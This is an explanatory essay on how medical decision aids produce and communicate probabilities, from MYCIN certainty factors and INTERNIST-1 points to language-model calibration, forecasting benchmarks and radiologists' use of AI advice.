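When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as a + b(1 − a). Suppose the factors are 0.4 and 0.3. The first rule removes 40% of the doubt, and the second removes 30% of the remaining 60%, so the total is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can approach 1 but never exceed it.

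Shortliffe and Buchanan offered this as an alternative to probability theory. Barclay Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that the combining rule follows from ordinary probability if one assumes the findings are independent. This assumption is stricter than the one in naive Bayes, because the findings must also be independent among all patients, sick and well. Two good signs of the same disease are unlikely to meet that condition. Even if tenderness and guarding were unrelated among patients with appendicitis and among those without it, they would occur together more often than chance in the whole population, because appendicitis makes both more common.

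In the worked case, tenderness raises the patient's probability from 20% to 50%, which is a certainty factor of 0.375. Guarding alone would raise it from 20% to 43%, a factor of 0.286. MYCIN's rule combines these into a factor of 0.554, which gives a probability of 64%. Bayes' rule gives 75% if the two findings are independent within each group, and 50% if guarding adds no information beyond tenderness.

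Adams also found that the assumption limits which numbers an expert can consistently choose. If the prior probability is 1 in 11 and one finding has a factor of 0.7, no second independent finding can have a factor above about 0.04. The specialists who wrote the rules had no way of knowing this. Certainty factors can also put hypotheses in the wrong order. In Adams's example, evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The first has a factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis gets the higher score. That is reasonable for a measure of how much the evidence changed each probability, but MYCIN used the factors to rank hypotheses.

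The MYCIN team knew about many of these problems. Their chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the original version subtracted the evidence against a hypothesis from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but one opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cut-off below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. In about 1977 the team changed the formula so that the same hypothesis would end at 0.99. Weak evidence could also add up too quickly. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 come to 0.97, even if all ten describe consequences of the same underlying fact.

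In principle, a factor measured a change in probability, but according to the chapter it also included how serious the condition was and how much the expert trusted the rule. One rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, partly because these bacteria often kill and resist common antibiotics. A doctor who read that number as a probability would overestimate how likely the infection was. Recommending treatment for a dangerous but unlikely infection may be sensible, but a single number can't show whether the infection is likely or merely dangerous.

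The team argued about this by email in February 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had worked out a consistent scale in steps of 0.05. William Clancey objected that nobody had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins worried that even if the team gave each number an exact meaning, doctors elsewhere would disagree with the numbers and refuse to use the program.

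MYCIN nevertheless worked well, and a 1979 experiment helps explain why. Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic covers many organisms, so the treatment could be right even when the list was wrong. Ten cases are few, but the result fits Dawes's finding that precise weights often matter little. It also means that MYCIN's good recommendations were weak evidence that its certainty factors were right.

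In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks as a replacement for the system Shortliffe had helped to invent. A belief network is a diagram of which facts depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. A builder who knows that tenderness causes guarding can draw an arrow from one to the other, and the program will stop counting guarding as separate evidence. But the builder still has to know about the connection and find probabilities for it.

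### INTERNIST-1's points

INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings that had taken 15 person-years to build. (Randolph Miller, a physician, is not the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) The medical literature seldom contained the figures the team needed, so they read what there was, consulted specialists and assigned three kinds of number by judgement.

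Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding should make a doctor think of a particular disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Import, also from 1 to 5, is how much a finding demands an explanation in any patient. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* gives a massively enlarged spleen as an example of import 5 and loss of appetite as an example of import 1. The program converted these ratings into points for and against each disease:

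| Rating | Finding present and explained by the disease (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, shows how this worked. Suppose a patient has jaundice (+4), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (+10) and a history of alcoholism (+10). He has no fever, though most patients with the disease do (−15), and he has one finding of import 2 that the disease doesn't explain (−6). The total is 3 points. A fever would have added only 1 point, because so many other illnesses cause it.

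A total of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. The program chose the highest-scoring disease once it was at least 90 points ahead. The team set the threshold at 90 because that was slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. When the lead was smaller, the program asked more questions, and if those ran out, it listed the candidates in order. This is a reasonable way to run a consultation, but a reader can't convert a lead of 60 points into a probability.

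The evoking strengths have a less obvious problem. A rating of 3 means that the disease is the most common cause of the finding, which depends partly on how common the disease is. INTERNIST-1 could therefore credit a common disease for being common with every finding it explained, whereas Bayes' rule counts the prior only once. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller later proposed two probabilistic readings of evoking strength, one based on its definition and one on how the scoring used it, and tested experimentally whether either was valid.

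The program also scored related findings separately, so it could count one underlying problem several times. When the liver fails to clear a pigment called bilirubin, the excess turns the skin yellow (jaundice) and darkens the urine. The alcoholic hepatitis profile lists jaundice, dark urine and bilirubin in the urine separately, for 4, 4 and 10 points. Together they add 18 points for what is largely one fact, nearly as many as the program gives a single finding for which the disease is the leading cause. The program's builders, Miller, Pople and Myers, wrote that such overlaps made it favour the most common explanation too strongly. They proposed adding an intermediate condition, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", which would explain all the signs and count once.

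INTERNIST-1's builders tested it on 19 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969, which included 43 major diagnoses. They excluded 23 other cases from that year because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one of the diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 diagnoses right, including those where it ranked the correct disease first but did not reach a firm conclusion. The patients' own hospital doctors got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. Getting 25 correct diagnoses was impressive for a program that scored diseases by adding up points, but its builders concluded that it was not reliable enough for use with patients.

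### Counting patients instead: the Leeds trials

At Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues chose a much smaller problem, sudden abdominal pain, and built an aid that used Bayes' rule with probabilities from patients' records. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared the aid with doctors on 304 patients as they came in. The aid's diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

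The program succeeded even though it treated signs of abdominal disease as independent, when they overlap a great deal. This may be because accuracy measures only whether the diagnosis was correct. An aid that counts tenderness twice will overstate the probability of appendicitis, but its answer is still correct if appendicitis was the most likely diagnosis anyway. Accuracy of 91.8% therefore doesn't show that the aid's probabilities were well calibrated.

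The Leeds group also tested how much the records contributed. For *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972), they ran the aid twice on each of 472 patients, once with figures from 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. The aid was significantly better than unaided doctors with the real figures, but not with the estimates. Because the patients and the system were the same in both runs, the difference must come from the numbers. This is a reason for caution about MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, whose numbers came mostly from experts' judgement, although those experts did not estimate probabilities in quite this form.

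The doctors' own diagnoses changed too. In *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) gave a simpler version of the aid to staff who had not used it before. During its first five months, the accuracy of the diagnoses doctors made without the aid rose from 73% to 84%. After the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback, the doctors' accuracy fell back towards its earlier level.

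The doctors made these diagnoses unaided, so they can't have improved just by copying the computer's answer. Using the aid may have made them examine patients more thoroughly, or its results may have shown them where they went wrong. The improvement soon faded, so it depended on continued feedback.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), a much larger study, also found an improvement. It covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of first diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the aid was installed to 65.3% while it was in use. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the computer's advice from the effects of closer attention, better record-keeping or anything else that changed in the meantime.

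### What the data supply and what the builder chooses

Records can supply the two frequencies in a likelihood ratio only if they cover enough patients. If a disease accounted for 6 of the 600 earlier patients at Leeds, the aid could have used only those six to estimate how often the disease causes vomiting. A builder also has to decide which hypotheses and findings to include before anyone can count.

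The weight of a finding depends on which hypotheses the aid considers. Suppose a raised white-cell count occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis, 80% of those with an inflamed gallbladder and 10% of those whose pain has no serious cause. If the aid considers only appendicitis and harmless pain, the likelihood ratio for appendicitis is 80/10 = 8. If the builder adds gallbladder disease, and it is as common as harmless pain, the finding occurs in 45% of patients without appendicitis and the ratio falls to about 1.8. The finding is now only weak evidence for appendicitis, although its frequency in each group of patients hasn't changed.

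So "not h" in the formula means "one of the other answers on the list, in these proportions". The house-price aid shows how much the builder decides. Le and colleagues divided prices into low, medium and high, and removed houses from the data until each band had 640. They then reduced 28 recorded features to six. Location was among the six, so it could count for or against a high price, but the features they left out could not count at all, however much they would have mattered to a buyer.

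The weight also depends on how the builder divides up the findings. The MYCIN team noticed that "if A or B or C, then D" gave different results depending on whether they wrote it as one rule or three. With a certainty factor of 0.3 and all three conditions true, one rule gives 0.3, while three separate rules give 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66 as each is applied. Splitting the rule more than doubles the final score, even though the evidence is the same.

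Newer aids that learn from images leave similar choices to the builder. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working skin-cancer aid that broadly follows Miller's sketch and gives each visual feature a weight. One form of the aid uses 12 named features, such as irregular pigmentation, that its builders took from another set of images. The other finds its own features, but the builder chooses how many, and they appear as "Feature 1" or "Feature 2" with example pictures. With eight such features, one version of the tool classified 140 test images about as well as the original image model. That result is encouraging for the seven diagnoses the tool covers, but if a user uploaded a picture of an eighth condition, the tool would still display evidence for and against those seven.

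Doctors can correct some of this themselves. Le and colleagues suggest letting the user multiply each weight by its importance, so that a dermatologist can set the weight of dense hair around a mole to zero, however strongly the model associates it with a diagnosis. This would correct an obvious mistake, but it would also let the doctor discount any finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis she already prefers.

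## How far a model's stated probability can be trusted

The Leeds group counted how often each finding occurred with each disease and multiplied the ratios. Most later aids learn all their weights together from past cases, which avoids double counting tenderness and guarding. This does not settle what the resulting probability refers to or whether it will hold for the next patient.

### From weights to a probability

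Logistic regression is the simplest common way of learning a probability. It adds up a number for each finding, much like weight of evidence, but it chooses the numbers jointly. Given enough records of the imagined patients with abdominal pain, it would arrive at something close to this, with logarithms to base 2 as before:

score = −3.19 + (4 × tenderness) + (0 × guarding) − (1.81 × still hungry)

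A finding counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if she doesn't. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so

probability = 1 / (1 + 2^(−score))

The patient had all three findings, which gives a score of −1 and a probability of 33%. This matches the earlier figure without double counting, because guarding gets no weight once tenderness is in the formula. (The sum assumes that hunger is unrelated to the other two findings.)

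To find these weights, the program starts with arbitrary ones and calculates a probability for every past patient. It then adds up a penalty for each patient, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. In base 2, the penalty for a patient who had appendicitis is 0.15 if the program gave appendicitis a 90% probability, and 6.6 if it gave 1%. The program adjusts the weights to lower the total and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

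A neural network that reads X-rays calculates its own features from the pixels instead of starting with a list of findings. It does this through many layers of weights, which training also sets. Its final layer works much like logistic regression, with one weighted sum, or score, for each diagnosis. To turn these scores into probabilities, the network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, a step called softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three diagnoses become 67%, 24% and 9%.

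Softmax always produces positive numbers that add up to 100%, so they look like probabilities even if someone uploads a photograph of a dog.

### Checking the number against past cases

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, with confident predictions that often turn out to be wrong. Part of the reason is that a large network that already gets every training case right can still lower its total training penalty by pushing its scores further apart, which makes its stated probabilities more extreme.

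Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group cases by stated probability, find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's share of cases. Suppose an aid gives 60 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 75% of them are ill. It gives another 40 patients a 20% chance, and 20% of them are ill. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

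A builder can reduce this error without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, the builder divides all the scores by a single number, chosen to fit past cases the network did not train on. Dividing the scores of 2, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the probability of the leading diagnosis from 67% to 51%. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so the method can't make the aid better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) also notes this limit.

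The correction fits the patients who supplied the past cases, and it may be wrong for patients elsewhere. For example, 20% of patients with abdominal pain might have appendicitis at the first hospital, but only 5% at a second hospital that sees more minor complaints. If a patient's findings multiply the odds of appendicitis by 4, the aid gives her a probability of 50% at either hospital, because the constant in its formula reflects the first hospital's rate. At the second hospital, her actual odds are 5/95 × 4 = 0.21, a probability of 17%.

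Another round of temperature scaling wouldn't help her, because 50% corresponds to a score of 0, which stays 0 whatever it is divided by. If the second hospital knows its own rate, it can lower the constant from −3.19 to −5.44, which changes the 50% to 17%. This correction works only if the findings mean the same thing at both hospitals. If the second hospital's surgeons record milder discomfort as tenderness, or its scanner produces grainier images, the weights are wrong too. The hospital then needs its own records to correct them, and a small hospital may not have enough.

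### What 60% means when experts disagree

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer for the past cases. For many X-rays, the builder has only experts' opinions. Suppose three of five radiologists call an image abnormal. The builder can use the majority view as the training label, "abnormal", which is the same label the image would get if all five had agreed. Or the builder can use the vote share, 60%.

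The two labels teach different things. As *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes, a forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier score by stating the true probability. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of p has an expected score of

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p²

which is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The logarithmic penalty has the same property. A network that trains on the vote share therefore does best by giving this image 60%. With the majority label it does best by giving 100%.

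On new images the effect is less extreme, because the network learns from many similar images whose panels reached different majorities. If 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of image abnormal, a random panel of five will have a majority for "abnormal" 68% of the time. A network trained on majority labels would give such images a probability near 68%, unless it had memorised its training images. With panels of 101 radiologists, the probability would be near 98%. Collecting more opinions therefore makes the overconfidence worse if the builder keeps only the majority label.

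Even the 60% is only the chance that another radiologist from the same pool would call the image abnormal, which may be far from the chance that the patient is ill. All five radiologists might put the chance of cancer at 15%. If three of them flag any image with a chance above 10% and two flag only those above 20%, the vote share is 60%. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging their experts' probabilities instead of their votes.

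On a question of values, a model's stated probability can only be a prediction of people's opinions. If three of five clinicians would operate on an 84-year-old man, a model could learn to output 60% for cases like his. He might want to know that doctors are divided, but the 60% would not be the chance that surgery is right for him.

### Getting a number from a language model

A large language model produces text a piece at a time and has no final layer with one score per disease, so anyone who wants a probability has to extract one. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods for doing this and sorts them into three families.

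The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. The user types "How likely is appendicitis?" and the model writes "80%". It produces that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure may not be based on any count of past patients.

A user can also estimate a probability by asking the model the same question twenty times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can vary. If 16 of the 20 name appendicitis, the user takes 80% as its probability. This measures only how consistent the model is, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will appear certain. Twenty answers also cost about twenty times as much as one.

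The last group of methods uses token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before producing each one the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can ask the model whether a patient has appendicitis, allow only "A" for yes and "B" for no, and compare the probabilities of the two letters. Without fixed options, the results are harder to interpret because the model may divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "appendicitis", "acute appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix".

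*Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that their token probabilities become less reliable after developers train them further on human preferences to turn them into assistants. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Tian and colleagues tested models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions in 2023. They found that asking the models how confident they were gave better-calibrated probabilities than reading their token probabilities, and cut the calibration error by up to half.

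On real patients neither method worked. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two language models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and tried to get the probability of three conditions. They compared the results with a conventional classifier that trained on the same hospital's records. These are the expected calibration errors for the larger language model, Llama 3 70B:

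| Source of the probability | Sepsis (43% of patients) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Token probabilities | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Conventional classifier | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The token method gave every patient a probability of sepsis between 32% and 34%. These figures look better than the classifier's because they are fairly close to the rate of sepsis, but they are useless for deciding who has it. Gao and colleagues also measured how often each method gave a sick patient a higher figure than a healthy one. Asking the model for a probability and using token probabilities both scored about 50%, no better than chance.

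The probabilities that models gave when asked were also unstable. When Gao and colleagues added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Since one added detail can't have improved the model's knowledge of cardiology, it more likely switched from giving most patients a high probability to giving them a low one. That would reduce the error because only 11% of the patients had heart failure.

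These models were small and are now old, and newer ones do better on some diagnostic tasks. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on four autoimmune diseases that cause blistering in the mouth. On the diagnosis each model favoured, their Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.104 for Claude and 0.109 for Gemini, but Claude's calibration error was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Claude's stated probabilities were probably too low, because a model that was right more than half the time and 25 points too confident would have a Brier score of at least 0.125. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence if it leads a doctor to order another test, but it could also lead her to ignore a good diagnosis.

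Recognising that a case is uncertain seems to be a separate skill. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025), which used records from a large American hospital database, the best off-the-shelf model recognised uncertain cases with an accuracy of only 0.057. Training specifically for the task raised accuracy to between 0.594 and 0.658, depending on the model. A general-purpose chatbot's low scores may therefore reflect its training as much as the limits of what such models could learn.

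### Forecasting as a test

Forecasts of public events resemble unclear questions because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast, but they can be checked later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts with the pooled forecasts of people on the website Metaculus. On a "clean" set of 414 resolved questions, the models' Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.212 to 0.248, and the human crowd's was 0.100. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. When the models gave an event about an even chance, it usually happened less than half the time.

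Models that can search for information have since done much better, although on different questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions written as of 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a certain figure. The models could search only material published before that date. On the 54 questions that matched a contract on the betting site Polymarket, six of the eight did about as well as the market price.

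Across all the questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores that work out at about 0.17 and 0.18. Their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 questions spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of about 0.06 by chance. Astra's result is therefore about as good as this test could detect, and Claude's is clearly worse. A user who wanted to act once the probability reached a certain level would have been better off with Astra. Some benchmarks treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, describes a Brier score of 0.20 as "good calibration".

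Performance also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. The models did best on health questions, many of which asked about events such as drug approvals, and did no better on culture and weather than if they had always guessed 50%. On 76 of the 287 questions, they did worse on average than a 50% guess, with or without search. When Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures, they found that models had relied on a specific rumour over a newer official statement, followed a public consensus that was wrong, or applied a true fact to the wrong case. A doctor could catch the last kind of error by reading the evidence, but not from a stated probability of 80% alone.

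Training can make a model's stated probabilities more reliable. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) rewarded a model with scores that are best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. Every version trained this way had a lower Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original model on 965 new questions. But this training needs known outcomes, so it can't use disputes that never have one.

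### What people do with the number

An accurate probability is useful only if it improves people's decisions, and early evidence suggested that it can. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. In the first, 445 people judged such things as whether a student would pass or whether a borrower was a good credit risk. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of how uncertain it was. Seeing the prediction raised accuracy a great deal. Also seeing its uncertainty raised accuracy a little more (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05), and people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

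The second experiment, with 600 people, compared ways of displaying the uncertainty. Showing a single value instead of a whole distribution made no detectable difference, and neither did using a needle on a dial instead of a pattern of dots.

Marusich and colleagues estimated the AI's uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and measuring how much the AI's probability varied. Before showing this uncertainty information to anyone, they used the true answers to check that it was informative. They write that the method would be "reckless and naive" without the true answers, which a real aid does not have. The experiment therefore tested good uncertainty information, and a real aid's may be worse. Even with good information, 141 of the 148 people who saw it did no better than the AI's own predictions.

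In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern using a real image model's own probabilities. Their 201 participants had to name plants and animals. Those who saw a ranked list of the AI's suggestions got 52% right, and those who also saw the probabilities got 57%. Participants would have got 59% right by always taking the first suggestion.

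Later work suggests that the format of a stated probability can matter in particular cases. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked the possible replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal or a traffic-light colour. In one case, the AI gave its wrong first choice 0.50 and the correct reply 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red. The correct reply was chosen by 96% of people who saw numbers and 84% of those who saw colours. In another case, the figures were 0.57 and 0.43, which both appeared as yellow, and 66% chose correctly with numbers and 88% with colours. These are single emails, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. Still, the colours, whose cut-offs someone had to choose, exaggerated a difference in the first case and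 hid one in the second.

Displaying a model's uncertainty cannot warn users about errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI's help, and uncertainty scores alone did not stop them from being overconfident in its predictions. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation of its uncertainty helped if the uncertainty was high, but had mixed effects if it was low.

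A more radical idea is to adjust the stated probability to suit the reader. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that adjusting a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they decide, improved people's decisions. This may be reasonable for a weather app, but a doctor who has decided to act when the probability exceeds 10% needs the real figure and would be misled by one that the designers had shifted to influence her.

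### Randomness and ignorance

When a model gives a patient a 60% chance of having a disease, the uncertainty can have two sources. Six in ten patients with the same findings may have the disease, and more records of the same kind wouldn't change that. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have been trained on few similar patients, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic and more examples would reduce it.

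Other things being equal, it seems sensible to rely less on an aid when it lacks relevant examples than when the outcome depends on chance. If the uncertainty comes from chance, the aid's 60% may be the best estimate anyone can make, and a doctor who replaces it with her own hunch will probably do worse. But if the model lacks examples of similar patients, a specialist who has treated them may know better.

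Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) tested whether people distinguish between "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty" in *Balancing the Unknown*, which reports two experiments with 80 participants each. People estimated a house price, saw the AI's price range and could then revise their estimate. In the first experiment, half were told that the range reflected data uncertainty and half that it reflected knowledge uncertainty. Both groups gave the advice less weight as the range widened, with no significant difference between them. In the second, one group saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The average weight on advice fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, but the source of the uncertainty again made no significant difference.

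Samples this small can't rule out a modest difference. But Holstein and colleagues explained the two kinds of uncertainty in a tutorial and excluded anyone who failed a test on it, so most users of a real aid would probably be less prepared to distinguish the two.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference when 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Randomness in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge both reduced reliance on the model, but randomness reduced it more. If the argument above is right, gaps in knowledge should have had the larger effect. People may take "the outcome is random" as a reason to ignore forecasts altogether, even though their own forecast is subject to the same randomness. An aid that separates the two kinds of uncertainty would be more useful if it also explained what each implies, for instance that the model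 had data on few patients over 80, so a second opinion could help.

### When the number deserves reliance

The most useful evidence for judging the 84-year-old man's 70% chance of malignancy would be how many earlier patients like him had cancer, among those to whom the same version of the aid gave about 70%. About 80 such patients would be enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly ten percentage points. They need to come from his hospital or one with a similar mix of patients. For a language model, the wording of the question also has to match, because adding one word about sex changed Llama's figures.

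A hospital could assemble this record from old cases, much as Wang and colleagues set their questions in the past. It would give the aid only what the notes contained on the day of the decision, then score its answer against the final diagnosis. The selective labels problem would remain, though, because many frail men like him never have a biopsy, and the record would be least reliable for these patients.

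The record would have to show good calibration and higher figures for patients with cancer than for patients without it. Ideally, a trial would then show that doctors who saw the figure made better decisions than doctors who didn't.

Even if no test will reveal what the shadow was, the hospital can check the aid against radiologists whose opinions were not used to train it. Across the images that the aid scores at 60%, about 60% of these radiologists' opinions should be "abnormal". If the aid passes this check, the hospital can trust its scores as forecasts of what radiologists think.

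A chatbot's "70% sure you should operate" can't be checked against any observed frequency, even if the same model forecasts elections well. The person deciding can instead ask for the chances of dying in surgery, of getting home again and of living two more years. A hospital can check each of those figures against its records.

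## Whether people give the aid's advice its due weight

Even if a hospital has checked its aid against old cases and the 70% it gives the 84-year-old man is sound, his doctors still have to decide how far to move their own estimate towards it. Meehl and Dawes expected people to move too little, while Shaw and Nave expect them to move too far. Experiments have found both errors, sometimes among specialists doing similar work.

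### An accurate aid that brought no gain

The most detailed evidence that experts make poor use of good advice comes from a chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in November 2025. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and asked them to diagnose past patients from Stanford. The radiologists saw X-rays either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider, then said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

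Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, because radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with the AI to another without it would have needed a very large number of them. One group of 159 read 60 patients' images each, 15 under each condition. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients' images four times, at least two weeks apart, with different information each time. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' images without the AI and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's judgements of the same image with and without the AI.

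The AI was a neural network trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It scored 0.85 on a scale that measures how reliably a reader gives sick patients higher figures than healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its figures with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have raised the score to 0.88. The participants had seen summaries of the AI's past performance and 50 example cases, so they had good reason to take it seriously.

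When participants could see the AI's figures, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%. But their answers came no closer, on average, to those of the expert panel that served as the reference standard. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Seeing the AI's figure helped when the figure strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. Seeing it did harm when the figure was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

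### Counting the same image twice

Agarwal and colleagues needed a second error to explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse, because giving the AI too little weight would not explain this by itself. A radiologist who adjusts her judgement in the right direction but not far enough may miss some of the benefit, but she won't make a worse decision than she would have made alone. She changes her decision only when giving the advice its due weight would also have changed it.

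Radiologists seem to treat the AI's figure as if it were separate from what they have already seen. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds that a patient has an infection. The haze on the X-ray takes her to 4 to 1, or 80%. The aid has read the same X-ray and also gives 80%. If she counts its figure as new evidence, she multiplies 4 by 4 and reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the aid based its figure on the same haze, it adds little to what she already knew, and the right answer may still be close to 4 to 1. The abdominal-pain aid made the same mistake when it counted tenderness and guarding separately.

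The researchers built both errors into one formula:

log(final odds) = b × (weight of evidence in the AI's figure) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who updates correctly has b = d = 1 and works out the AI's weight of evidence given what she already knows. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, with the AI's weight calculated as if they had not seen the image themselves. The paper calls the low b "automation neglect" and the failure to allow for overlap "signal dependence neglect". (The 0.26 multiplies the evidence in the AI's figure, so it can't be compared with the GPs' weight on advice of 0.54.)

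In the example, the fitted formula gives odds of 4^0.26 × 4^0.87, or about 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the radiologist ends up close to the right answer. If the aid had analysed an unrelated blood test, the correct odds would have been 16 to 1, and her estimate would have been far too low.

The errors don't always cancel, because overlapping evidence can also move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients like this one have the condition, the radiologist says 60%, and the aid says 30%. Taken alone, the aid's figure is evidence for the condition, since it is twice the usual rate. But it is based on the same image the radiologist read, and it is lower than her estimate. If the aid reads images at least as well as she does, its figure should lower her estimate, but the formula raises it to 64%.

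Few people would knowingly reason like that, but the radiologists' averages in the experiment show something similar. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average probability, although correct updating would have lowered it. The experiment doesn't show individual radiologists moving away from the AI in this way.

The researchers grouped the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect a person's error, then measured the radiologists' actual error. Error is the gap between the stated probability and the panel's answer, which is coded as 0 or 1.

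| What ignoring the overlap would do | Share of readings | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Move the reader the right way, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Move the reader the right way, but perhaps too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Move the reader the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

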